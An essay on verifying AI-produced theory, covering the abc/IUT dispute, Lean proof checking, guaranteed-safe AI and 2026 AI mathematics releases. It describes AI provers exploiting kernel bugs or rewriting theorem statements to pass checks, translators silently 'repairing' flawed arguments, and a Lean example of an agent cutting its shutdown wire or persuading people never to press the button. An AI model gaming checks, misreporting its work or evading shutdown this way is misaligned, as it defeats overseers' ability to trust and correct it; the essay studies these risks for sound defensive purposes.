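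In July the team published an interim report. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still didn't understand why two calculations of the same volume were supposed to be "tautologically equivalent". The team wouldn't say whether the gap was in the proof or in its own understanding.

Strikingly, a team with different loyalties ended up at the same place as Conrad's correspondents, though this doesn't mean the team endorses the case against the proof. Kiran Kedlaya, another core member, said in 2018 that Scholze and Stix had found a way the argument couldn't work, so a correct version would have to do something subtler. He has since concluded that a miscommunication made the theory look inconsistent, and he considers its status unresolved.

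Mochizuki has started his own formalisation, with Hoshi among his collaborators. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) divides the work into five stages and says it is still early in the first, which covers the disputed step. He considers the logic of that step simple, and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without misinterpretation. He says his code already records the logic of the last part of the argument, but he describes the code as "skeletal" and had not released it publicly as of April. Skeletal code can show how the parts of an argument are meant to fit together without establishing that each part is true, so critics will need to see the completed code.

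Lean could end the dispute if Mochizuki is right, because publishing a complete formal proof would be enough. It's much less useful if he is wrong. Timothy Chow, commenting on Woit's post, points out that nobody can formally prove that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing. Mochizuki could say that the people who failed to formalise his argument hadn't understood it. A disproof of the abc conjecture would refute him, but hardly anybody expects one, because the conjecture is probably true. Someone might also prove the conjecture in Lean by a different route, which would not settle whether IUT is correct.

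The same would be true of an AI's theory. Suppose an assistant says a design will always obey a shutdown command and gives an argument that nobody can follow. If researchers try to formalise the argument and fail, they won't know whether the design is unsafe, the argument is wrong or they have missed something. They would need to decide beforehand how long to keep trying before treating the failure as a reason to reject the design.

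### How far the comparison with AI goes

If people have only about a year to correct AI theorists before the systems become too powerful, none of these disputes would have been settled in time. Checking took nineteen months in the best case, with an eager author, and mathematicians still disagree about the abc proof after fourteen years.

AI will make some of this much faster. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that a model took 11 days to complete a formalisation that Anthropic had expected to take years. An AI that wrote its own proofs in Lean from the start would spare its reviewers much of the work Hales had to do. However, experts already understood and accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The LANA team is stuck on one step that its members don't understand, and faster formalisation would help only if the AI could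 find the missing reasoning or show that there wasn't any.

An AI author would also be much easier to question. Scholze and Stix got their week with Mochizuki after a senior colleague of his offered to arrange a meeting. An AI could explain a difficult step to hundreds of readers at once, as often as they liked and at whatever level they needed. This might have resolved the abc dispute early if the problem was only poor communication. But Hoshi has explained the theory to a small and highly qualified group for more than a year, and many of its members still don't follow the crucial step. More explanation can't supply a missing argument, and an AI trained to satisfy its readers might eventually produce an explanation that persuades them anyway.

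An AI might also give up a mistaken claim more readily than a person would, since it has no career to protect and pride may be less of an obstacle. But it could concede every objection, including bad ones, which would give reviewers no more information than an author who concedes none.

Mathematicians can wait for a disputed proof to be settled, an advantage that alignment theorists may lack. Mathematicians who doubt a theorem can avoid using it, as they did with Kapranov and Voevodsky's, and work on something else. The abc conjecture has been open since 1985, and leaving it open does little harm. A company that doubts its AI's theory of corrigibility can do the same, but only by not building the system that the theory was supposed to make safe. With a competitor close behind, the company would be under pressure to treat "99% sure" as good enough, or to accept the word of the dozen people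 who claimed to understand the theory.

The other is an agreed standard. Mochizuki and his critics disagree about almost everything in his proof, but they agree on what the abc conjecture says, so a complete formal proof of it would be hard for either side to reject. Foundational theory often lacks this kind of agreement, because people don't yet know which statement they want proved. Topaz notes that Lean checks whether an argument is logically consistent but leaves human mathematicians to judge whether the definitions and statements are the right ones. The members of the Italian school and their successors needed decades to find definitions that everyone could use, even though they were among the best geometers in the world and had plenty of concrete surfaces to test their ideas on.

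Reviewers of AI-written theory could copy what worked in these cases. When Voevodsky lectured on the material and Deligne checked each step, Voevodsky discovered an error that seminar audiences had missed for years. Scholze told his checkers where to look, and developers could similarly ask an AI to identify the least certain step in its argument. They could also have several people read the argument separately and report where they got stuck before discussing it. If the readers all got stuck at the same step, as readers of Mochizuki's papers did, developers would have a reason not to rely on the theory until somebody could explain that step, even if nobody had found an error in it.

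## What proof assistants can and cannot certify

If AI systems wrote foundational theory in a formal language, software could check every step of their proofs, so reviewers wouldn't have to spend years checking them. But someone would still have to decide whether the theorems were the ones people needed.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it treats a proof as a kind of program. Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Types prevent certain mistakes by programmers, such as trying to double a word.

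A mathematical statement in Lean is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term, or expression, that has that type. If P and Q are statements, P → Q is the type of functions that turn a proof of P into a proof of Q. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives the example of modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true:

```lean
theorem modus_ponens {P Q : Prop} : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
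  fun f p => f p
```

The statement comes before the ":=" and the proof comes after it. The proof is a function that takes a proof *f* that P implies Q and a proof *p* of P, then applies *f* to *p*. The result has type Q, as the statement requires. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically.

The term for a serious theorem can be enormous, so people usually write short commands called tactics, and Lean builds the term from them. The software that builds the term doesn't have to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the result. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Programs that search for proofs don't have to be reliable either. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) used untrusted search programs to look for infinite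 algebraic counterexamples. They could miss a counterexample or submit a bad file, but they couldn't get a false theorem past the kernel. Proofs that the kernel accepted would likewise be usable even if the AI that wrote them were careless or scheming.

Every proof also needs starting assumptions, called axioms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026, all based on three axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets you pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets you treat equivalent things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number.

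Anyone can add axioms to a Lean file, including false ones, and Lean will accept whatever follows from them. People can also write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry", so both are easy to detect if someone runs it. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) automates this check. Whenever its code changes, software checks the axioms behind 61 important theorems and then behind all 260 in the library.

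### What people still have to trust

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the listed axioms. This guarantee is much stronger than passing a test because it covers every case. It still depends on the kernel, the axioms, and the statement with all the definitions it uses.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what readers must trust. Its main theorem needs four axioms beyond the usual three, and the proof assumes two published results. The proof also runs 25 checking programs through Lean's compiler for speed, so readers must trust the compiler. They must also trust that the theorem's statement, which uses four short definitions, matches the intended claim. They don't have to trust the Python programs that helped find the proof, and how the Lean code was written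 doesn't matter.

The kernel can contain mistakes. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which lets someone prove a false statement and from there prove anything. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, but developers introduced several into Lean 4 when they added features to make it faster. *Lean4Lean* is a second, separately written checker, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the other. Its developers also want to prove that it is correct, but in 2024 they had only partly done so.

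Human mathematicians are unlikely to stumble on a bug that proves the theorem they wanted. An AI trained to get proofs accepted is more likely to find one, because training would reward it as much for exploiting a bug as for finding a real proof. Checking important proofs with several independent kernels would make bugs much harder to exploit. However, this works only for features that all the kernels support, and the other checkers can't yet run those 25 compiled programs.

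A simpler way to cheat is to change the statement being proved. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that some AI tools built into code editors may rewrite theorem statements and definitions as well as proofs. Developers can prevent this by keeping the statement in a file that the AI can't edit and accepting only a proof of that statement from approved axioms, though somebody still has to write the statement first.

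### A correct theorem about a useless definition

Suppose an AI assistant has to prove that an agent permits shutdown, and submits this file:

```lean
structure Agent where
  signal  : Nat → Prop   -- a shutdown signal reaches the agent at time t
  running : Nat → Prop   -- the agent is running at time t

def PermitsShutdown (a : Agent) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, a.signal t → ¬ a.running (t + 1)

def wireCutter : Agent where
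  signal  := fun _ => False
  running := fun _ => True

theorem wireCutter_permits : PermitsShutdown wireCutter :=
  fun _ s => False.elim s
```

Under the definition, an agent permits shutdown if, whenever a shutdown signal reaches it, it is no longer running one step later. The agent in the theorem has cut the wire to its shutdown button, so no signal ever reaches it and it runs forever. It satisfies the definition vacuously, in the same way that a person with no children can truthfully say that all their children are doctors. The theorem is correct and its proof is valid, even though nobody can shut the agent down.

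The mistake is in the specification gap, the difference between what a formal statement means and what its author meant or needs, so a better kernel wouldn't help. To find it, someone has to read the first nine lines of code. They can skip the last line, which is the proof, however long it is. They should also ignore the names and comments, which don't affect whether Lean accepts the theorem. Lean would still accept it if "PermitsShutdown" had an unrelated name.

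People could repair the definition by requiring at least one signal to arrive. But then an agent could switch off for one step and start again, because the definition doesn't cover later times. If they also required the agent to stay off, it could build a second agent to continue its work. If they defined the signal as someone pressing the button, whether or not the wire is intact, an agent could satisfy the definition by persuading everyone never to press it.

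One easy precaution is to test the definition before using it. People can ask the assistant to prove that the wire-cutting agent fails the definition and that an obviously obedient agent meets it. They can also play the builder-breaker game with the definition, asking other AIs for the worst agent that still meets it.

Ordinary mathematics has the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. It presents three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements. One is correct. Another omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point, which makes the statement false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. The third reverses the order of two phrases, so it means only that for every point there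 is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself.

The false version would probably cause less trouble than the trivial one, because an AI that tried to prove the false version would get stuck and somebody might ask why. The trivial version has a one-line proof. A developer who collected whatever an AI managed to prove would get few false statements but might get many trivial ones. Training on successful proofs could also lead to trivial theorems, by rewarding an AI for choosing definitions that make them easy to prove.

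### How often translation changes the claim

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and researchers increasingly use AI to translate it into Lean, which is called autoformalization. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions its researchers gave their AI, which describe wrong, empty or trivially true translations as "the #1 failure mode of autoformalization". Under these instructions, the AI must not weaken a claim, add assumptions or choose definitions that make the conclusion automatic. If it can't prove the real statement, it must leave the proof unfinished and tell someone.

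*LeanSide* (2026) has some of the clearest figures on how often translations go wrong. The system checks students' written proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts compared the steps with the system's interpretations and judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (just under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (nearly 19%).

In 12 cases, the system corrected a student's small mistake without being asked. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and then multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't compile that, so the system kept revising the translation until it compiled, even though it was instructed to preserve what the student meant. It was therefore about eleven times as likely to misrepresent a wrong step as a correct one, and wrong steps are where a checker matters most. If an AI theorist's informal argument contained a similar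 slip, Lean might accept a repaired version while people kept relying on the flawed one they had read.

Translations by people contain errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a standard set of problems for comparing AI provers and found 16 that nobody could solve as stated, because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. In other cases, the formal problem was easier than the original. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the familiar rule *a − b + b = a* is false when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs its AI judges to look for this kind of mismatch.

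The original text can also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) took 227 statements from four university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction. None of the textbooks had an official Lean version, and a statement can have several good translations, so researchers couldn't score an AI just by comparing its answers with a key.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found that automatic translations into formal language usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning, and that relying on them "risks false assurance". Another AI can help by comparing the formal statement with the original, as *CriticLean* (2025) proposes. But this again relies on an imperfect judge, and a translator trained to satisfy that judge could learn to exploit its mistakes.

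These error rates don't apply directly to foundational theory, which is probably harder to translate. Experts can check the translation of a textbook theorem because they agree on what the theorem means, but there is no agreed meaning of manipulation against which to check an AI's formal definition.

### Alignment theory in Lean

Little foundational alignment theory seems to have been formalised in Lean so far. In one clear example of safety theory in Lean, researchers at Google DeepMind formalised the main result of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in 2023. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the original paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023).

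DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023) is still a good model of how to present such work. It keeps the debate protocol, the definition of an honest player and the final theorems in separate files from the details of the proofs, so a reader can study the claims without reading the proofs. The theorems show that the protocol works with a judge who meets their formal conditions, but people have to find out by experiment whether real judges do.

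*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the much older von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. This is part of the basis for the utility functions in much of alignment theory, so a verified version is useful. The paper also claims "machine-checked guarantees" for alignment, but its definition of aligned preferences includes a clause labelled "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". The proof assistant Lean doesn't check whether the formula under a label matches it, so a person has to say what counts as catastrophic.

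*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to prove what follows from a set of rules for AI agents that do security work. It separately lists what must be true of a real system for the theorems to apply. For instance, the software that monitors the agent must catch every action it is supposed to catch, which Lean can't establish.

Other parts of agent foundations would be good candidates for checking with a proof assistant. One is a result about cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

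It might seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect, but Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The programs find the proof and cooperate. (Real programs can't search forever, so they need a more careful version of the argument.)

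Formalising the argument would be worthwhile because it is short, exact and easy to get wrong. A formal proof wouldn't show whether real AI systems resemble programs that decide by searching for proofs.

Löb's theorem also creates a difficulty for agents that delegate. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* discusses an agent that wants a subordinate with more computing power to prove things on its behalf. To accept all the results in advance, the agent has to believe that whatever its subordinate proves is true. If both use the same logic and the agent can prove this about every statement, then by Löb's theorem it can prove every statement, including false ones. The agent could add the belief as an axiom. It could then prove that results in the old logic are true, but not that results in its new, stronger logic are, so it could fully trust only subordinates that reasoned in a weaker logic than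 its own.

The problem arises only when the agent trusts a subordinate's proofs without looking at them. If the subordinate hands over a complete proof, the agent can check it and doesn't need any general belief about the subordinate's reliability. AIs that passed theoretical work from one generation to the next could avoid the problem for the theorems in that work by passing on Lean proofs.

Formalizing logical induction would be a larger project. Its market test and its algorithm have exact definitions, and Lean could check the long proofs that connect them. This would make people more certain that the algorithm passes the test, which few people doubt, but it would give them no new reason to think it is the right test.

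Proof assistants would help with theorems about shutdown in a similarly limited way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from conditions based on those of Soares and colleagues and aims to prove that its agents meet them. It acknowledges that developers would still have to train accurate stand-ins for the values in the theorem, so some of the risk moves into the training data and the tests. Conversely, Thorstad argues that theorems about the difficulty of achieving shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before we can infer much from them about the danger from real AI.

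### Proving AI systems safe

Some researchers want to use formal proof on AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a numerical bound on the risk that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

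Proponents of formal verification compare the present state of AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers understood the theory better. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI, but they can't rule it out, especially if the AI can tell when it is being tested. A proof doesn't have this weakness, regardless of who built the AI or whether anyone understands its internal workings.

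The world model could be weak or strong. At the weak end, developers might train a neural network to simulate the world and hope it was accurate. A stronger version would use models of cause and effect that human experts had fully audited, and a still stronger one would derive its models from the laws of physics. Specifications also range from weak to strong. They could be the intuitions of a panel of judges, hand-written rules for a few limited properties, or, at the strongest, a complete account of everything people want in every situation.

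Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a perfect world model, and they suggest that the guarantee should reflect the model's uncertainty. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

If each step of a thousand-step plan has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the plan is guaranteed a 99.9% chance of finishing without error. That guarantee drops to about 37% if the chance of error per step is one in a thousand, even though the proof is just as rigorous.

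Verifying a large neural network directly is far beyond current tools, so some researchers propose extracting what it has learned and putting it into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that worked out how a small network added numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same, and proved that the program was right for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that this approach has a limit, since a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother. Judging whether someone is being manipulated may also be too hard to write down as a program.

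The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's proposed actions.

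Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He stopped funding research to train specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the same abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that this freed £18 million for better verification tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

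The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on a general toolkit for formal verification and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new security projects sharing £22 million, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The earlier theoretical work included Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety, which is close to agent foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it as closed, though many other theory projects are still active.

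Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because formal verification has already worked there. In an earlier American military programme, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But the current programme has shifted from showing that a powerful AI is safe to protecting other systems from it.

Ammann expects human judgement about specifications and their assumptions to matter more as AI does more of the proving, because "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications and find their hidden assumptions. The same tools could help reviewers of foundational theory, although Ammann acknowledges that the success of ARIA's programme depends partly on the AI assistants being reliable and aligned.

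### Whether the model of the world is the hard part

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a popular software-testing tool objects that Dalrymple and colleagues haven't solved the safety problem and have "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

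Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the objection with the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal methods to show that certain bugs wouldn't make the rover's landing software fail. But about half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software has accounted for only around 20% of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80% in place.

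Proving things about biology is even harder. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof that they can't make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to check that the machine matched the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

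A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson had attacked a far more ambitious proposal than the one Tegmark and Omohundro made. Their examples included a machine that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating anybody. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the proof is possible because a list replaces the term "harmful", and the list wouldn't include a newly designed virus.

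Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that an AI will meet some requirement, then presumably no other method can ensure that it will. They add that an AI can seize control only if it can predict the results of complicated plans, so a world too chaotic to model would also be hard to take over.

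The first part of the reply is a convincing case for writing assumptions down, since people can't dispute an assumption they don't know about, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be true. The point about takeover is weaker, because an AI may understand the world very well in a form that no human can audit. If developers asked the AI to write the world model, they would again be judging its work on a question where they knew less than it did.

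*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) objects instead that any sound verification system has limits that unlimited computing power wouldn't remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can capture. This is less damaging than it sounds, because developers don't need to verify every possible AI and can choose to build only those whose safety they can prove. They would have to accept any resulting loss of performance and persuade their competitors to accept it too.

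Dickson doubts that AI will make the approach work in time. He expects it to help a lot with proofs, but much less with building models and specifications, where human experts have already spent millions of hours. He isn't convinced that even a vast number of AIs, each as good as a human expert, would bring a breakthrough soon. If only a superintelligence can supply the missing models, they will come too late. Nobody knows how much so many AIs could do, but it seems likely that proofs will become easy to produce before trustworthy world models do, because software can check a proof much more easily than it can check that a model matches the world.

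The people who are supposed to do the correcting are the hardest part of the world for a theory of correction to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what a person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe whatever the person does within that range. This works well for a self-driving car, which can keep its distance from a pedestrian who might step in any direction, but less well for an AI that talks to its operators. If the range includes every way a person might react to an argument, almost nothing the AI says will count as safe. To narrow the range, somebody has to decide which reactions are reasonable and which result from manipulation.

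## How AI-produced mathematics has been checked

Mathematics should be the easiest place to check theory written by AI, because it has exact problem statements, proof assistants and thousands of trained readers. In the second half of 2026, AI systems began producing results faster than those readers could read them. Mathematicians' efforts to deal with these results are the nearest thing to a trial run for leaving foundational alignment theory to AI.

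### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a case where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In this case, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as the official version of the problem allows.

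The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People guided the search. The official problem has four versions, two asking for a proof of smoothness and two for a disproof, and OpenAI suggested the two kinds to separate groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other prize problems and showed them that solution. Staff also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster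 and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI used their ideas, and that the company denies it.

Mathematicians mostly believe the result because Lean accepted it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute is more careful, calling the problem apparently solved, with the proof still to be examined. Mathematicians have been much slower to understand the proof. The written version is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

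For a prize problem, this is mainly a disappointment. It would be more serious for a theory of corrigibility, since developers who didn't understand why a design was safe might not notice when a later change to the system invalidated the safety argument.

### What the Lean code certified

OpenAI published a paper in English and a proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the Lean proof does not certify the English paper.

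Their first example resembles the unrequested repairs that LeanSide made to students' proofs. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate their argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the right factors, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

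Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes, although nobody has shown that the written argument there is wrong. According to Lemma 8.6 of the paper, four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain quantity. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both a bound and the method of proving it. The final theorem is unaffected because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's stronger estimate. But a mathematician who used Lemma 8.6 would be relying on a claim that this Lean code doesn't establish.

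Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No computer can solve that problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. Their result covers every possible ambiguous text, so it doesn't rule out comparing one lemma with its translation. Once they told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the mismatch in under four minutes.

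### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, came from one agent responding to one prompt.

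The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a large step towards the Riemann Hypothesis. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs might have problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

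One day after releasing its mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University says he wasn't surprised that an error had spread through several manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

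This is a small, real example of the danger Bowkis and colleagues described, in which many papers depend on one hidden mistake. There may be other cases. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and found three manuscripts about the Baum–Connes conjecture, a problem linking geometry and algebra, that share one construction. A defect in that construction could invalidate all three.

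Mathematicians still have most of the reading to do. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

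A badly written proof can still be correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but nobody can yet say which. As of late November, mathematicians seem to have neither confirmed nor refuted most of the claims that lack Lean proofs. One of these, the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, claims only part of what the Riemann Hypothesis implies for that function. If the Lean proof of the hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November is right, the manuscript's claim about the function is true even if its own argument is wrong.

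Press coverage has already overstated how well AI-produced mathematics has been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. According to Mediafax, the group had said that its participation was not an endorsement and that mathematicians still needed to examine the work.

If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 had no Lean proof. If a competent referee needed two full weeks for each, clearing this backlog would take 432 weeks, or about nine years of full-time work, to check results that took the equivalent of about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro to produce. The two weeks are a guess, and probably too few for the manuscripts of 170 or 200 pages. Two hundred referees could in theory finish in a month, but only a handful of people can referee some of these subjects,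 and they have other work.

Outside experts can decline to check AI-produced mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to so many files being published at once and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A company that planned to have outside experts check its AI's theory of agency couldn't count on their cooperation.

### How the formalised results have fared

Results with Lean proofs have fared better under checking so far. In August, OpenAI published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs of the main results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking that release has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no remaining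 confirmed error in a principal result. One apparent error was the reviewer's own, caused by a PDF conversion that had removed the bar above a symbol.

By contrast, the mistake that invalidated three manuscripts in October was a wrong sign, which is the kind of error Lean is good at catching. The comparison isn't fair, though, because OpenAI chose ten results to present in August and released hundreds in October. The proofs that are easiest to formalise may also be the least likely to contain errors.

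Twelve statements are quick to read, but people get statements wrong too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from the journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found errors in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. A larger collection of formal conjectures has needed 511 corrections for 3,604 statements.

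Experts wrote these translations of settled mathematics, and more than a fifth were still wrong after human review. It is encouraging that AI found the errors and that nobody has reported more since the researchers released the corrected set. By 2 October, one company's prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, so stating theorems precisely may soon take longer than proving them.

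Readers can't always rely on a label that says a result is formalised. In Xie's sample, 19 of the 38 families carried such a label for their headline result, including two where the initial reading had inspected only part of the formalisation. Some other families had Lean proofs only of a related result. One manuscript claims that the largest possible set of a certain kind of quantum measurement in six dimensions has exactly three members. Its Lean proof shows only that the set has at most five, and the claim of exactly three depends on a numerical computation. For another result, the catalogue lists no formalisation, while the documentation claims full coverage. Xie's survey used AI to read the manuscripts and didn't run any of the Lean code, so its entries also need checking.

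### AI systems as referees

The obvious way to clear a backlog of AI-produced mathematics is to have other AIs referee it. The best evidence that this can work comes from OSVerify, a system that looks for mistakes in ordinary written proofs without a proof assistant. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision.

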